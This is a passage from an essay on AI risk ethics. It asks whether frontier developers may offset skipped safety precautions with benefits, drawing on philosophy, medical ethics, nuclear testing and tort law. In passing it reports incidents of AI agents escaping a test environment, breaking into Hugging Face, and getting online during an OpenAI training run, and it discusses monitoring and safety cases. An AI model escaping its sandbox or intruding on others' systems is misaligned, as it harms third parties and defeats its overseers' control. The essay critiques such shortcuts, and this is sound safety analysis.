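A developer doesn't have to settle this dispute, because both sides condemn Greg, and a company that cites a drug's benefits to justify skipping a hacking test is in Greg's position. The patients correspond to those in one river, and the firms that the company's AI agents might break into correspond to those in the other.

#### Delay

Another concern is that most emitters buy offsets after they have emitted, which leaves extra gas in the air for a while. Barry and Cullity calculate that this delay does little harm. Carbon dioxide does its damage over more than 1,000 years, so removing it a year late leaves roughly a thousandth of the expected harm. Broome estimates that a lifetime of emissions causes six months of lost life, so offsetting them all a year late would cause about four hours. A lifetime of driving does more harm, and most people accept driving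 for convenience.

Delays in safety work are much more dangerous with AI. If Amodei was right that a swarm of agents might take over the internet within a year, a safety technique that is ready a year after the model it was meant for may come too late to prevent the damage.

### Good deeds that earn no credit

Some reductions in risk don't count as legitimate offsets even if they help the right people in time. In *Offsetting and Risk Imposition*, Barry and Cullity (2022) look for a rule that separates legitimate offsets from illegitimate ones. Berkey describes the cases Barry and Cullity use in *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?*

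In one case, the people downstream pay a boater to extract 100 units of toxin from the river. He does it, then goes boating and puts 100 units back. The river is no more toxic than before, but he already owed them the extraction, so he can't also use it to offset the toxin from his trip. Likewise, a developer can't offset new risks with safety work that it had already promised or had a duty to do. OpenAI's improvements after the Hugging Face attack were worth making, but the company owed them to everyone its agents might reach, so it can't use them to justify another shortcut.

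In another case, a boater pays his neighbor Ned to cancel a trip that would have released 100 units, then takes a trip himself that releases the same amount. Barry and Cullity argue that the boater gets no credit for stopping Ned. Their test compares the danger people face with the danger they would have faced if neither man had gone out.

Berkey agrees about this case but thinks the test is too strict. Suppose the boater could run an extractor for $100 or pay Ned $100 to stay home. Everyone accepts that he may go boating if he runs the extractor. The people downstream then have little reason to mind if he pays Ned instead, because their risk is the same. If no extractor exists, however, nobody may go boating, and Ned's bad intentions don't make it permissible for the boater to go.

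This is close to the argument that a careful developer has to take shortcuts to keep a reckless one from leading. The developer is like a boater who offers to take Ned's trip for him. The comparison is a little unfair, because a careful developer says it will do less harm than its rival would. If Ned's trip would have released 500 units of toxin and the boater's releases 100, the town gains, and it seems harsh to give the boater no credit. But the town gains only if Ned stays home, and a developer's shortcut seldom stops its rivals from going ahead.

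### Wrongness, blame and the price of a wrong

In *Moral Offsetting*, Foerster distinguishes between a good deed cancelling the wrongness of another act and cancelling only the blame for it. Jeff, a former vegetarian, now eats meat but gives an extra $200 a year to animal charities because he has calculated that the gift prevents as much harm as his meals cause. If the gift cancels the wrongness, Jeff does nothing wrong by eating meat. If it cancels only the blame, eating meat may still be wrong, but Jeff is no worse a person overall than if he had done neither.

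Under most moral theories, Jeff's gift doesn't cancel the wrongness of eating meat. A Kantian, who holds that people must never treat anyone merely as a means, judges the meal by itself, and a gift to someone else can't change what kind of act it was. Many consequentialists agree, because Jeff could be a vegetarian and still make the gift, which would be better than eating meat and making it.

Some consequentialists are an exception, because they compare an act with what the person would actually have done otherwise. If Jeff wouldn't have given the money as a vegetarian, then eating meat and giving leaves the world no worse, so on this view he may do it. A company could similarly argue that it would never have funded its safety team without the revenue from an early release. But then the company's own unwillingness to pay for safety would justify its taking less care. Critics of this kind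 of consequentialism cite such results as a reason to reject it.

Foerster, however, thinks a sufficiently good deed can outweigh a bad one when we judge how much blame a person deserves, provided the person did the good deed at least partly for the right reasons. Someone who gives a kidney to a stranger mainly to feel better about eating meat, but partly out of concern for the stranger, still deserves a lot of credit. A company that develops a drug to cure people likewise deserves more credit than one that develops it to repair its reputation, but that credit doesn't make it right to skip a test.

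John and colleagues add a general argument against offsets that help other people. If a big enough good deed can make some small wrong permissible, then a slightly bigger deed should do the same for a slightly worse wrong, since it would be arbitrary to draw the line exactly between them. Repeating this step enough times leads to a deed big enough to permit arson. Anyone who thinks that no good deed could permit arson has to deny that good deeds can make even small wrongs permissible, or accept a sharp line somewhere.

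One can resist this argument, because many ordinary distinctions have no sharp line. Some men are bald, for example, though nobody can say which lost hair made them so. But the argument is still awkward for defenders of shortcuts. Someone who thinks a new antibiotic makes up for an unmonitored hacking test has to explain why a cure for cancer wouldn't make up for releasing a model without checking whether it can help make a biological weapon. Alexander, who blogs about ethics, agrees with Askell's earlier view that people can offset carbon emissions but not the nuclear bombing of a city. Askell has since co-written the paper that rejects carbon offsets as well.

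### A drug and a safety discovery

So a good deed can cancel a danger the way Meg's does only if it reduces the same kind of risk for the same people before the danger arrives. It must also be reliable and go beyond what the person already owed.

Suppose a company skips a test of its model's hacking ability, and scientists use the model to find an antibiotic. The drug reduces a different risk for mostly different people, and only after years of trials. A better argument for the company is that anyone might need an antibiotic one day. If the skipped test adds 1 in 10 million to everyone's chance of dying and the drug cuts that chance by 1 in a million, each person on Earth is safer than if the company had done neither.

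This is the strongest case for counting a medical breakthrough as an offset, but it holds only if the drug couldn't have been developed without the shortcut. Barry and Cullity make the same point about emissions. Someone who could do a thing without serious risk to others can't justify doing it the risky way by spending the money saved on other good works.

A company could conceivably direct benefits to the same people it puts at risk. If it skipped testing whether its model could help people make biological weapons, it could pay for vaccines or protective masks against the most likely attacks. These would protect people from the danger the test was meant to detect, provided they were ready before the release. But the company would have to decide which defenses to buy, and how many, without the test results, and running the test would almost certainly cost less.

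#### Whether capability work pays for safety work

Safety research looks like a much better offset than a drug, since it reduces the danger AI creates and protects the people AI endangers. Its defenders argue that researchers can learn how the most capable models go wrong only by studying such models. Someone has to build these models, and selling them funds both that work and the safety researchers. Amodei's view that current models are a gold mine of insight supports the point about studying them.

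If the argument is sound, the research justifies the risky work rather than offsetting it, because the research couldn't happen without that work. In Foerster's example, a man blocks the only path to five people in danger, so a rescuer has to step on his foot to reach them. John and colleagues make a similar point about a business trip whose profits pay for the traveler's carbon offsets. They regard taking the trip as choosing the lesser evil.

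Developers should welcome this, because a justification would help them more than an offset could. But the justification covers only what the research needs. Researchers need a capable model, perhaps with its classifiers off, but they don't need developers to skip monitoring or shorten release tests. Monitoring also produces records that researchers can study, so it often helps the research.

The revenue argument does more to justify an early release, because releasing early may bring in money that releasing later wouldn't. Some critics answer that no safety result so far has matched the speed-up that the companies' models have caused. They are right to compare the two, but nobody can measure either well enough to know whether the claim is true. Suppose a company's models bring dangerous capabilities closer and raise the chance of a catastrophe from 5% to 6%. Its safety research would have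 to cut the new risk by a sixth just to get back to 5%. A technique that cut it by a tenth would be an excellent result, but would still leave the risk at 5.4%.

The monitoring that OpenAI installed after July shows how hard it is for a company's safety work to reduce risk by more than its models add. Other developers can learn from the monitoring, but the escape it caught in September was by one of OpenAI's own agents. To show that its capability work has improved safety overall, a company would need a result that made the world safer than it would have been without the company's models. None of the safety measures described so far has clearly done that.

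### A fair share of the risk

Perhaps developers don't need to offset every risk they impose. Drivers put pedestrians in danger every day, and hardly anyone thinks they must first make up for it. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), Sven Ove Hansson tries to explain when this is acceptable. He assumes that everyone has a right not to be exposed to danger by others, and asks what can override it.

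He works through five answers, each of which repairs the one before:

1. A greater benefit outweighs the risk, whoever receives it. This lets a company endanger one person to enrich another.
2. The risk brings a greater benefit to the person exposed. This respects her rights but would stop nearly all traffic, because a pedestrian gains nothing from a stranger's drive.
3. Several people face the same risk, and the arrangement as a whole benefits her. She may drive too, so traffic is allowed. But this covers only exchanges of like for like.
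4. The risk belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. She puts up with a factory whose products she never buys, while people near another factory put up with the one that supplies her.
5. The system works to her advantage and is also equitable. Without this condition, a society could give all its dangerous jobs to a lower class whose members were only slightly better off than they would be outside it.

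Hansson settles on the fifth rule, under which a developer has to give each exposed person reasons why the system is good for her and gives her a fair share. Adding up everyone's benefits and risks and reporting the total, as the first rule allows, would not be enough.

Frontier AI might pass that test for someone who uses a chatbot every day and whose doctor uses a more capable one. It seems less likely to pass for someone with no internet access, who bears the same risk of catastrophe but has so far received little in return. A company that wanted to meet Hansson's standard could do something about this, for instance by making medical uses cheap in poor countries or by paying for the damage its agents cause.

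The rule also has a weakness, because a developer could call AI as a whole a system that benefits everyone and then treat any shortcut as part of that system. That would repeat the mistake of counting all the good AI does as a reason for skipping one test. A person exposed to the risk can reasonably ask whether the system works better for her with the shortcut than without it. It plainly did not work better for her without the monitors that were missing in July.

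Hansson's concern for individuals can lead to more deaths overall. He imagines a gas leak at a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only repairman, who then has a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbors a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Releasing the gas means about ten expected deaths instead of fewer than one. Hansson thinks a rational manager may still release it, to avoid treating the repairman so unfairly. Many people would think that fairness to the repairman doesn't justify about nine more expected deaths, at least if he was willing to go.

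### Chances beforehand or fates afterward

Contractualists hold that an act is wrong if it breaks rules that no one could reasonably reject. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed the view partly as an alternative to adding up benefits. Each person may object only on her own behalf, so ten million people with a slight discomfort can't combine their objections to outweigh that of one man whose death would relieve it. His objection is stronger than any one of theirs.

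The view has difficulty with risk, as Endörfer (2025) explains in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* with the example of air travel. Ten million people who never fly live under flight paths, and each has a 1 in a million lifetime chance of serious injury from falling debris, so about ten of them will be hurt. The question is whether airlines may fly.

Ex ante contractualists judge an activity by people's prospects beforehand. They permit flying because a 1 in a million chance of injury is a weak objection, while travelers would lose a great deal if flying were banned. Frick (2015) takes this view in *Contractualism and social risk*. Ex post contractualists judge by how people can be expected to fare afterward. Because so many people face the risk, somebody will almost certainly lose an arm, and that person's objection is stronger than any traveler's wish to fly. Taken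 strictly, this view would ban air travel and much else.

Endörfer thinks the ex ante view also has a defect. Jeb, an Amish farmer, loses his left arm to a piece of debris. If only the risk he faced beforehand matters, the airlines owe him compensation only for that risk. If $1 million would be fair compensation for an arm, a 1 in a million chance of losing one is worth $1, which would be a callous amount to offer Jeb. Endörfer argues that the ex post view can explain why Jeb should get the full $1 million, and that it forbids less than its critics think.

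Both views apply to AI, but they treat scattered harms and shared catastrophes differently. In the table, an AI system adds a 1 in a million chance of death for each of 8 billion people. These risks are independent in the first row, as with accidents in hospitals and factories, while in the second row everyone lives or dies together.

| How the risk falls | Added risk for each person | Expected deaths | Chance that anyone dies |
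|---|---|---|---|
| Separately | 1 in a million | 8,000 | practically 100% |
| On everyone at once | 1 in a million | 8,000 | 1 in a million |

An ex ante contractualist sees no difference between the rows, because each person's prospects are the same. An ex post contractualist objects strongly to the first row, where thousands of people will certainly die, but has a harder time condemning the second, since probably no one will ever be in a position to complain. Endörfer suggests that ex post contractualists might discount harms that unlikely. They would then be strict about scams and break-ins but fairly relaxed about extinction, the opposite of what most people worried about AI would want. Compensation can't correct this, because extinction leaves nobody to compensate.

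Suikkanen proposes in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* that we count both the harms people suffer and the risks they live under. This seems better suited to AI. A person who spends 20 years under a real threat of catastrophe can object to that threat even if the catastrophe never comes. And if a developer's AI agent breaks into her firm, the developer owes her for the damage, not for the small chance of damage she faced the day before.

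### A veto for everyone

Häggström's complaint that developers never ask the people they endanger suggests the simpler rule of imposing no risk without consent. Hansson shows that this fails as a general rule, because anyone in a town could forbid everyone else to drive, and their neighbors could forbid them to heat their houses with coal. Everyone would block everyone else, and hardly any technology, even a safe one, would survive. Fried argues more broadly in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that principles against harming others work only in a few odd cases, and would rule out all action if people applied them to ordinary activities that carry some risk.

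One could instead ask what people would agree to under fair conditions. But people differ in how much risk they would take for a given gain, and reasonable people might still differ under ideal conditions. Hansson doubts that anyone has shown how they could agree without first adopting the same attitude to risk.

Developers can get actual consent when only a few people face the risk. A developer that wants to test its agents on real computer systems can ask the owners, pay them, and stay away from the systems of those who refuse. Doctors ask patients for consent in much the same way. A company cannot ask 8 billion people, but this does not excuse it from asking when only a few are at risk.

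For risks that reach everyone, the usual fallback is collective consent. Citizens or their representatives decide by a fair procedure which risks to allow, and people who lose the vote accept the result because they had a say and may win the next one. Broome's distinction between the two duties helps explain how this differs from a company deciding by itself. He thinks that governments, unlike individuals, have a strong duty to make things better overall, and that they can't do this without weighing benefits to some people against harms to others. A developer that defends a shortcut by totaling the world's gains and losses is doing a government's job without authorization from voters.

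Collective consent has limits too. Voters in the United States can't consent for people in India, who would also suffer in any catastrophe. The vote also has to be on the right question. People can want AI to go ahead and still want the companies to finish their tests, so support for the technology isn't consent to shortcuts.

The same difficulty affects opinion polls, which are a weaker substitute for a vote. Nearly anyone will say yes to safer AI if they don't have to give anything up for it. A useful question would include what people would give up, such as getting medicines a month sooner, and roughly how much danger the extra month would remove. If a large majority still preferred to wait, it would be very hard to claim that the public had accepted the risk. A company would not have permission to endanger the minority even if a large majority preferred speed.

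## What medicine, engineering and law allow organisations to risk

Doctors and engineers endangered others in pursuit of something valuable before AI developers did. Doctors have had to decide what they may try on a volunteer for the sake of a possible cure, engineers have had to decide how safe a reactor must be before anyone lives near it, and judges have had to decide who pays when something goes wrong. Their written answers differ a good deal in how much the value of the goal counts.

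### Medical research

After the Second World War, an American court in Nuremberg tried 23 people, 20 of them doctors, for murder and torture in experiments on concentration camp prisoners. *Fifty Years Later* (Shuster, 1997) recounts the defense lawyers' argument that the experiments, which included exposing prisoners to extreme cold and high altitude, were necessary to protect German airmen and soldiers, and that the good of the state came before that of the individual. Andrew Ivy, an American physiologist who testified for the prosecution, said there was no justification for killing five people to save five hundred.

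The judges convicted 16 of the defendants and set out ten principles for experiments on people, now known as the Nuremberg Code. Under the sixth principle, the risk "should never exceed that determined by the humanitarian importance of the problem," so researchers may run a greater risk to cure malaria than hay fever. The Declaration of Helsinki, adopted by the World Medical Association (WMA, 1964) and revised several times since, looks stricter. In its current wording, the aims of research "can never take precedence over the rights and interests of individual research participants." Doctors must respect this even in a public health emergency, when new treatments may be urgently needed.

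The two rules are compatible because they limit different things. Suppose a malaria trial gives each volunteer a 1 in 1,000 chance of serious injury. Malaria may be important enough to justify that risk, but the researchers still can't enroll anyone who refuses, however many lives the drug might save. Consent isn't enough either. If the trial were testing a slightly better hay fever pill, the same risk would be unacceptable even if every volunteer agreed to it. Both documents include both limits. The Nuremberg judges called voluntary consent "absolutely essential," and the Declaration allows doctors to carry out a study only if its importance outweighs the risks and burdens to the participants.

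Ivy and another prosecution witness, the psychiatrist Werner Leibbrand, disagreed about American experiments in which researchers had infected hundreds of prisoners with malaria. Ivy thought the experiments were justified because malaria was an important problem and the prisoners had volunteered. Leibbrand thought they were wrong because prisoners cannot volunteer freely. Neither thought the importance of malaria could justify the experiments without consent.

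No developer can get the consent of everyone its models might harm, but much of the Nuremberg Code applies even without consent. The second principle allows an experiment only if it is expected to produce results that researchers can't get by other means. A shortcut usually fails this test, because the developer could have proved the same theorem or found the same drug with the precaution in place. The tenth principle requires the scientist in charge to be prepared to stop at any stage if the experiment seems likely to injure someone. OpenAI was poorly prepared to stop on September 20, when a training run continued for more than two hours after an alert that an agent was online.

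The judges wrote the Code to protect people taking part in experiments, and Hugging Face was not taking part in one. A developer might raise this as an objection, but it gives Hugging Face more reason to complain, since a volunteer is told what might happen and can leave. A better objection is that under strict research rules, patients die while good drugs are still in trials. Doctors know this and mostly keep the rules anyway, partly because few people would volunteer for researchers they couldn't trust. The rules are also less rigid than they sound. According to Shuster, no country has adopted the whole Code as law, although its requirement of informed consent is now accepted everywhere.

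### The Trinity test

Physicists once faced a version of this problem in which everyone on Earth was at risk. In 1942 Edward Teller, then working on the theory of the hydrogen bomb, suggested that an atomic explosion might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, releasing energy that might spread the reaction around the world. Robert Oppenheimer took the idea to his superior, Arthur Compton. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) quotes Compton's later recollection that he thought it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

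Taken literally, that rules out any chance at all. But according to the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed him in 1959, Compton said he would have called off the test if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower (Kent, 2003, *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*). Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. With about 2.3 billion people alive at the time, the first figure implies about 6,900 expected deaths and the second about 770.

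Either number might look acceptable in a war that killed tens of millions, but probably no one ever calculated it. Kent could find no results from which anyone could have derived a probability. When he asked the physicist Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work on the bomb, Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Bethe also thought Buck had misunderstood. Kent is less sure, because Compton apparently never corrected a story that made him look willing to gamble with the fate of humanity.

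The physicists calculated whether burning air would lose energy faster than it gained it. Where they were unsure, they deliberately exaggerated the danger, for example by assuming that nitrogen nuclei fuse far more readily than they do. Even so, they found that the hot air would radiate energy away faster than fusion could supply it at every temperature they considered. The margin was narrowest, a factor of about 1.6, at temperatures that no bomb then planned could have produced in a large enough volume of air. Bethe told Horgan that the answer was "absolutely clear" before the test, and that as he watched the explosion he worried only that the bomb might not go off properly.

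#### What was still unresolved

The written version of the calculation ends less confidently. In it, Teller and two colleagues left open a "distant" possibility that air might burn in some more complicated way, and called further work "highly desirable." Häggström takes this as evidence that the people in charge went ahead without knowing that the atmosphere was safe. He compares it with the technical report on GPT-4, in which OpenAI wrote that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, and that further research was needed.

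That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the report dates from August 1946, 13 months after the test, and can't show exactly what the physicists had established by July 1945. Bethe's confidence can't show it either, since he described it decades later. The physicists' reassurance was also more conclusive than that of OpenAI's testers. The physicists had an argument from well-understood forces that the reaction would die out, while the testers had tried to get GPT-4 to do something and seen it fail, and someone else might succeed with a better method.

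Ord gives a better reason for doubt, which is that nobody outside the project checked the physicists' work. Wartime secrecy prevented outside review, and the physicists had strong reasons to want a reassuring answer. The report stayed classified until 1973, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. Scientists from the same laboratory later made a serious mistake in a similar calculation. Before the Castle Bravo test of 1954, they assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing to the explosion. It contributed more than the form they were counting on, and the bomb exploded with three times the predicted force.

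A safety argument can't show that a risk is lower than the chance that the argument is wrong multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it is. To use invented numbers, if a proof of zero risk has a 1 in 100 chance of containing a serious mistake, and the chance of catastrophe given such a mistake is 1 in 1,000, the total risk is 1 in 100,000, which is above either version of Compton's limit. NASA's managers trusted a similarly weak estimate before the Challenger launch in 1986. OpenAI's safety case for its September training run had the same kind of flaw, because it assumed the model couldn't reach the internet.

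Ord suggests that, despite the secrecy, the physicists could have had a separate team analyze the problem from scratch and another group make the strongest case against going ahead. Neither would have taken long compared with the three years between Teller's suggestion and the test. Germany had surrendered by July 1945, so a few weeks' delay could no longer have let Hitler get the bomb first, though people were still dying every day in the war with Japan.

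### How small a risk has to be

Physicists had to reassure the public again around 2000, when Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to run a new particle collider. Some people feared it might create a strange form of matter that would consume the Earth. One group of physicists used observations of exploding stars to argue that the chance of this was below 1 in 50 million over the collider's ten-year life, and called that a safe limit.

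Kent multiplied that upper limit on the risk by the 6 billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. He argued that nobody would have authorized the collider if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people, so the physicists were wrong to present the limit as sufficient reassurance by itself. The leader of a panel at CERN, the European physics laboratory, called Kent's multiplication "absurd." Kent does not think the true risk was as high as the limit, and according to accepted theory it was zero.

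Kent then worked out what limit would match the rules for radiation. British authorities required nuclear waste sites to keep the risk of serious harm to the people most exposed below 1 in 100,000 a year, and to keep reducing it until it was below 1 in a million. He assumed that a typical accident would kill about five people. Killing everyone would be more than a billion times worse, so the matching limit is about 1 in 10¹⁵ a year, and lower still if future generations count.

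No AI developer could show that its models meet that standard. Kent concedes that it may be too strict for research that could do great good, but adds that benefits can only justify a risk, not make it negligible. A developer that omits a precaution on the grounds that the danger is tiny therefore can't support that claim by citing its achievements in drug discovery or mathematics.

#### An upper limit and a duty to keep improving

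Most safety regulators don't try to set one acceptable level of risk. The usual British approach is to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes its three bands. Nothing can justify risks in the top band, while those in the bottom band are so low that they need no further reduction. In the middle band, an organisation may run a risk only if it has done everything reasonably practicable to reduce it.

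The "reasonably practicable" standard requires more than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. In 1949, an English court considering the death of a miner under an unsupported section of tunnel held that an employer could leave out a precaution only if its cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk. Suppose a precaution costs $3 million and would prevent $1 million of expected harm. Under an ordinary comparison, the company could skip it. But if a regulator treats a cost as grossly disproportionate only when it is more than five times the expected harm, the company has to pay for it.

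The upper limit is harder to defend on consequentialist grounds, since a big enough benefit could outweigh a risk slightly above it. But a fixed limit protects the few people who would bear most of the danger while others got most of the benefit. It also guards against wishful forecasts, because the organisation that wants to run the risk usually supplies the estimate of the benefit, and it can nearly always imagine one large enough to justify the risk.

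According to Khlaaf and Myers West's *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed that nuclear power should cause at most about one death a year for every 10,000 people exposed, roughly the risk that people accept in everyday life. Engineers were to aim for a risk at least a thousand times lower. Evan Hubinger estimates that AI has a more than 10% chance of causing human extinction within a decade, which works out at about 1% a year, or 100 times Starr's maximum.

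If Hubinger is right and Starr's limit applies, no benefit can justify the risk from frontier AI as a whole, and a shortcut adds to a total that is already too high. A defender could reply that Starr was writing about power stations, whose neighbors could get electricity elsewhere, while the patient in Bostrom's surgery comparison has no alternative. This is a fair objection to applying Starr's limit, but surgeons must also take every reasonable precaution, and the middle band of ALARP already covers that case. A developer in that band could hardly have refused to monitor one hacking test because of the extra computing cost.

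Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies of using an arms race with China to weaken safety limits, and point out that Starr developed his methods during the nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union. That history is less encouraging than they suggest, because Starr's limits were for civilian power stations, and weapons builders in the same period took much bigger risks, as the Castle Bravo nuclear test showed. But most frontier models are commercial products, so power stations are the closer precedent.

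#### What AI companies use instead

AI companies mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, rather than for how much harm is likely. Ziosi and colleagues found that some companies, including Meta, stop a release or further development when a model reaches a threshold, while Anthropic and OpenAI use thresholds to decide which safeguards to add. Many companies leave no safety margin for mistakes in their tests, although the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires one. In the United States, airlines and aircraft makers have less freedom because the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

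A company can use a capability threshold to decide when to add safeguards, but the threshold doesn't limit how much risk may remain afterwards. Without such a limit, nobody can say whether a shortcut leaves too much risk.

Under a principle called "globally at least equivalent," engineers may accept a new risk if they have reduced risk at least as much elsewhere in the system. A railway that replaces its signals might accept a slightly higher risk of one fault in return for a much lower risk of another. The same passengers bear the added risk and benefit from the reduction, much as when a boater cleans the river he pollutes. This kind of offsetting depends on measuring both risks on one scale. Ziosi and colleagues doubt that this is possible for harms as different as cyberattacks, discrimination and biological weapons.

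### Negligence and the Hand formula

American courts usually hold a person liable for an accident only if that person was careless. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while the man in charge of it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand proposed that leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of an accident without it and L the size of the loss. Economists later refined this by comparing the cost of each extra precaution with the harm that it would prevent. At the efficient level of care, as Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, explains, one more dollar spent on precautions prevents exactly one more dollar of harm.

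Suppose monitoring a hacking test would cost $200,000. Without monitoring, there is a 5% chance that agents escape and do $10 million of damage, and monitoring would stop four out of five such escapes. It would prevent 0.05 × 0.8 × $10 million, or $400,000, of expected harm, which is more than the monitoring costs, so the developer is negligent if it doesn't monitor the test. If the test were only about the model's politeness and the chance of an escape were 0.1%, monitoring would prevent $8,000 of expected harm, and the developer could reasonably leave it out.

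The achievement affects this calculation only through B. If monitoring would delay a drug by a week, the harm to patients during that week is part of the burden of monitoring. The Hand formula thus leads to much the same comparison as before, between a shortcut's marginal benefit and the risk it adds. Juries seldom see the formula. Judges normally ask them what a reasonable person would have done, which leaves more room for sympathy with a company that cures diseases.

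The formula also assumes that the company can pay for the harm it does. Lawyers call a company that can't pay "judgment-proof". Suppose a developer has $500 billion in assets and could take a precaution that would remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company can't lose more than it has, so it expects to pay only $50 million if it skips the precaution. A $200 million precaution would therefore be worth its cost to society but not to the shareholders.

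Trout gives several other reasons to expect frontier developers to take too little care, including overconfident founders and a race for market share. He proposes making developers insure against catastrophes, preferably through a specialized insurer that they own jointly and that would monitor them. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so he has a professional interest in the idea. Insurance can also make a company careless by paying for its mistakes, but an insurer that stands to lose billions would at least have a reason to ask whether a test environment was connected to the internet.

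### Whether valuable activities should escape strict liability

Under strict liability, American courts make anyone who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity, such as blasting with dynamite, pay for the harm it causes, even if they were careful. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, publishes Restatements that many courts follow, although they are not laws. It has twice revised its account of which activities are abnormally dangerous.

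Section 520 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1977) lists six factors for deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, including the likelihood and size of the harm, whether reasonable care could remove the danger, and how common the activity is. The sixth factor is whether the activity's danger outweighs its "value to the community." According to the official commentary, a community may depend so heavily on a dangerous industry, such as oil wells in Texas and Oklahoma, that courts should not treat it as abnormal.

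A frontier developer could use that factor to argue that it should pay only when someone proves it was careless, citing its proofs and drug candidates as evidence of its value to the community. But the oil town shares in the profits and jobs as well as the danger, while someone in another country whose business an AI agent has wrecked may have received none of the profits or jobs.

The institute dropped the factor from the *Restatement (Third)*, published in 2010. Under section 20, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use. Dropping the factor makes sense because strict liability doesn't forbid the activity. A quarry may go on blasting as long as it pays for the neighbors' broken windows. If the blasting is as valuable as the quarry's owner says, the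 quarry should be able to afford the repairs.

There is still a reasonable argument for counting the value of developers' achievements, because developers collect only part of the good they do. A proof may help mathematicians for centuries and earn the company almost nothing. If the company had to pay for all the harm from its work but received little of the benefit, it might do too little of that work. But governments can reward such work with grants or prizes, while leaving victims uncompensated would make a few unlucky people bear the losses from work that benefits everyone.

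The newer rule would not automatically cover AI. Using a chatbot is now very common, and a break-in that only copies data may not count as physical harm. Running hundreds of agents with hacking skills and no safeguards is much less common, so a court's answer might depend on how narrowly it described the activity. A developer can also usually prevent escapes with reasonable care, in which case a court would apply ordinary negligence law. If a court did impose strict liability, the developer would have to pay for harm caused by a shortcut even if taking it was justified.

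### What juries think of companies that do the arithmetic

Under the Hand formula, companies compare the cost of safety with the harm it would prevent. Some companies have regretted making this comparison in writing. In 1972 a Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and another car hit it from behind. The Pinto caught fire, killing the driver, Lily Gray, and severely burning her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw. Ford's own crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable, and there was evidence that changes costing about $15 per car would have made it much safer.

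In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company*, the jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensatory damages and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million. An appeal court upheld the reduced award in 1981, citing evidence that Ford had put off fixing design defects after "balancing human lives and limbs against corporate profits." One document in evidence recommended delaying a safety feature for two years to save $20.9 million.

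The public remembers a different document, a 1973 memo in which Ford employees compared the cost and benefit of preventing fuel leaks:

| | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burns prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| **Total benefit** | | | **$49.5 million** |
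| **Cost of the change** | 12.5 million vehicles | $11 | **$137.5 million** |

The law professor Gary Schwartz showed in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that people had misunderstood this memo. Ford wrote it for federal regulators who were considering a new rule. It covered fires after rollovers, rather than rear-end crashes, in cars and light trucks from every American manufacturer. The value of $200,000 per life came from the regulators. With the other figures unchanged, the benefit would have exceeded the cost at any value above about $690,000 per life. American regulators now use values above $10 million, which is well over $1 million in 1973 money, so the same method would now favor the change.

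The economist W. Kip Viscusi tested how people react to such analyses in *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000). He gave almost 500 jury-eligible adults different versions of a case in which a car's design had led to deaths by burning. In some versions the company had never compared the cost of a safer design with the lives it would save. In others it had made the comparison and decided against the change, and the value it put on a life varied. The mock jurors tended to punish the company more heavily if it had done the analysis. They also tended to set a higher award when the company had put a higher value on a life. Viscusi suspected that they used that value as a starting point for choosing the punishment.

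He considers this perverse, and he is clearly right in one respect. A company that puts a higher value on life will choose more safety, so jurors who punish it more are discouraging what they presumably want. Punishing the analysis itself also favors companies that do none, since they may kill just as many people but have no memo that a lawyer can use as evidence.

The jurors' reaction is partly reasonable, though. A company that counts the expected deaths and goes ahead has made a deliberate choice, and people usually judge deliberate harm more severely than carelessness. Jurors may also object to a manufacturer deciding that a safety measure is too expensive, because it may keep much of the money saved while its customers bear the danger. If a regulator makes that decision, the savings go to everyone who buys a car. Viscusi's mock jurors responded to a written case without deliberating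 as a real jury would, so the size of their awards is a poor guide to what an AI company would have to pay.

AI developers have the same reason to avoid putting risk estimates in writing. Suppose an engineer writes that a hacking test has a 5% chance of letting agents escape and that monitoring would cost $200,000. If the company then skips the monitoring, that note could be the most damaging document in a later trial. A cautious lawyer might advise the engineer not to estimate the chance, and then nobody would know that the monitoring was worth buying.

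Courts and regulators can weaken this incentive by treating the absence of an analysis as a fault in itself. According to Ziosi and colleagues, European rules already require developers to explain in a report on the model why they decided to release it. A developer that cited a drug discovery as a reason could state in the report which precaution it left out, how much sooner patients would get the drug as a result, and what chance of harm it accepted.

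## Promises, integrity and the staff who carry them out

A developer that explains a release afterward can choose reasons to fit what it has done. Promising beforehand leaves it less room to do this, and safety frameworks consist largely of such promises. But when a promise becomes hard to keep, a company may argue that breaking it would do more good. Philosophers have answered that argument in two different ways, by asking what a commitment means to the person who has it and by examining the consequences more closely.

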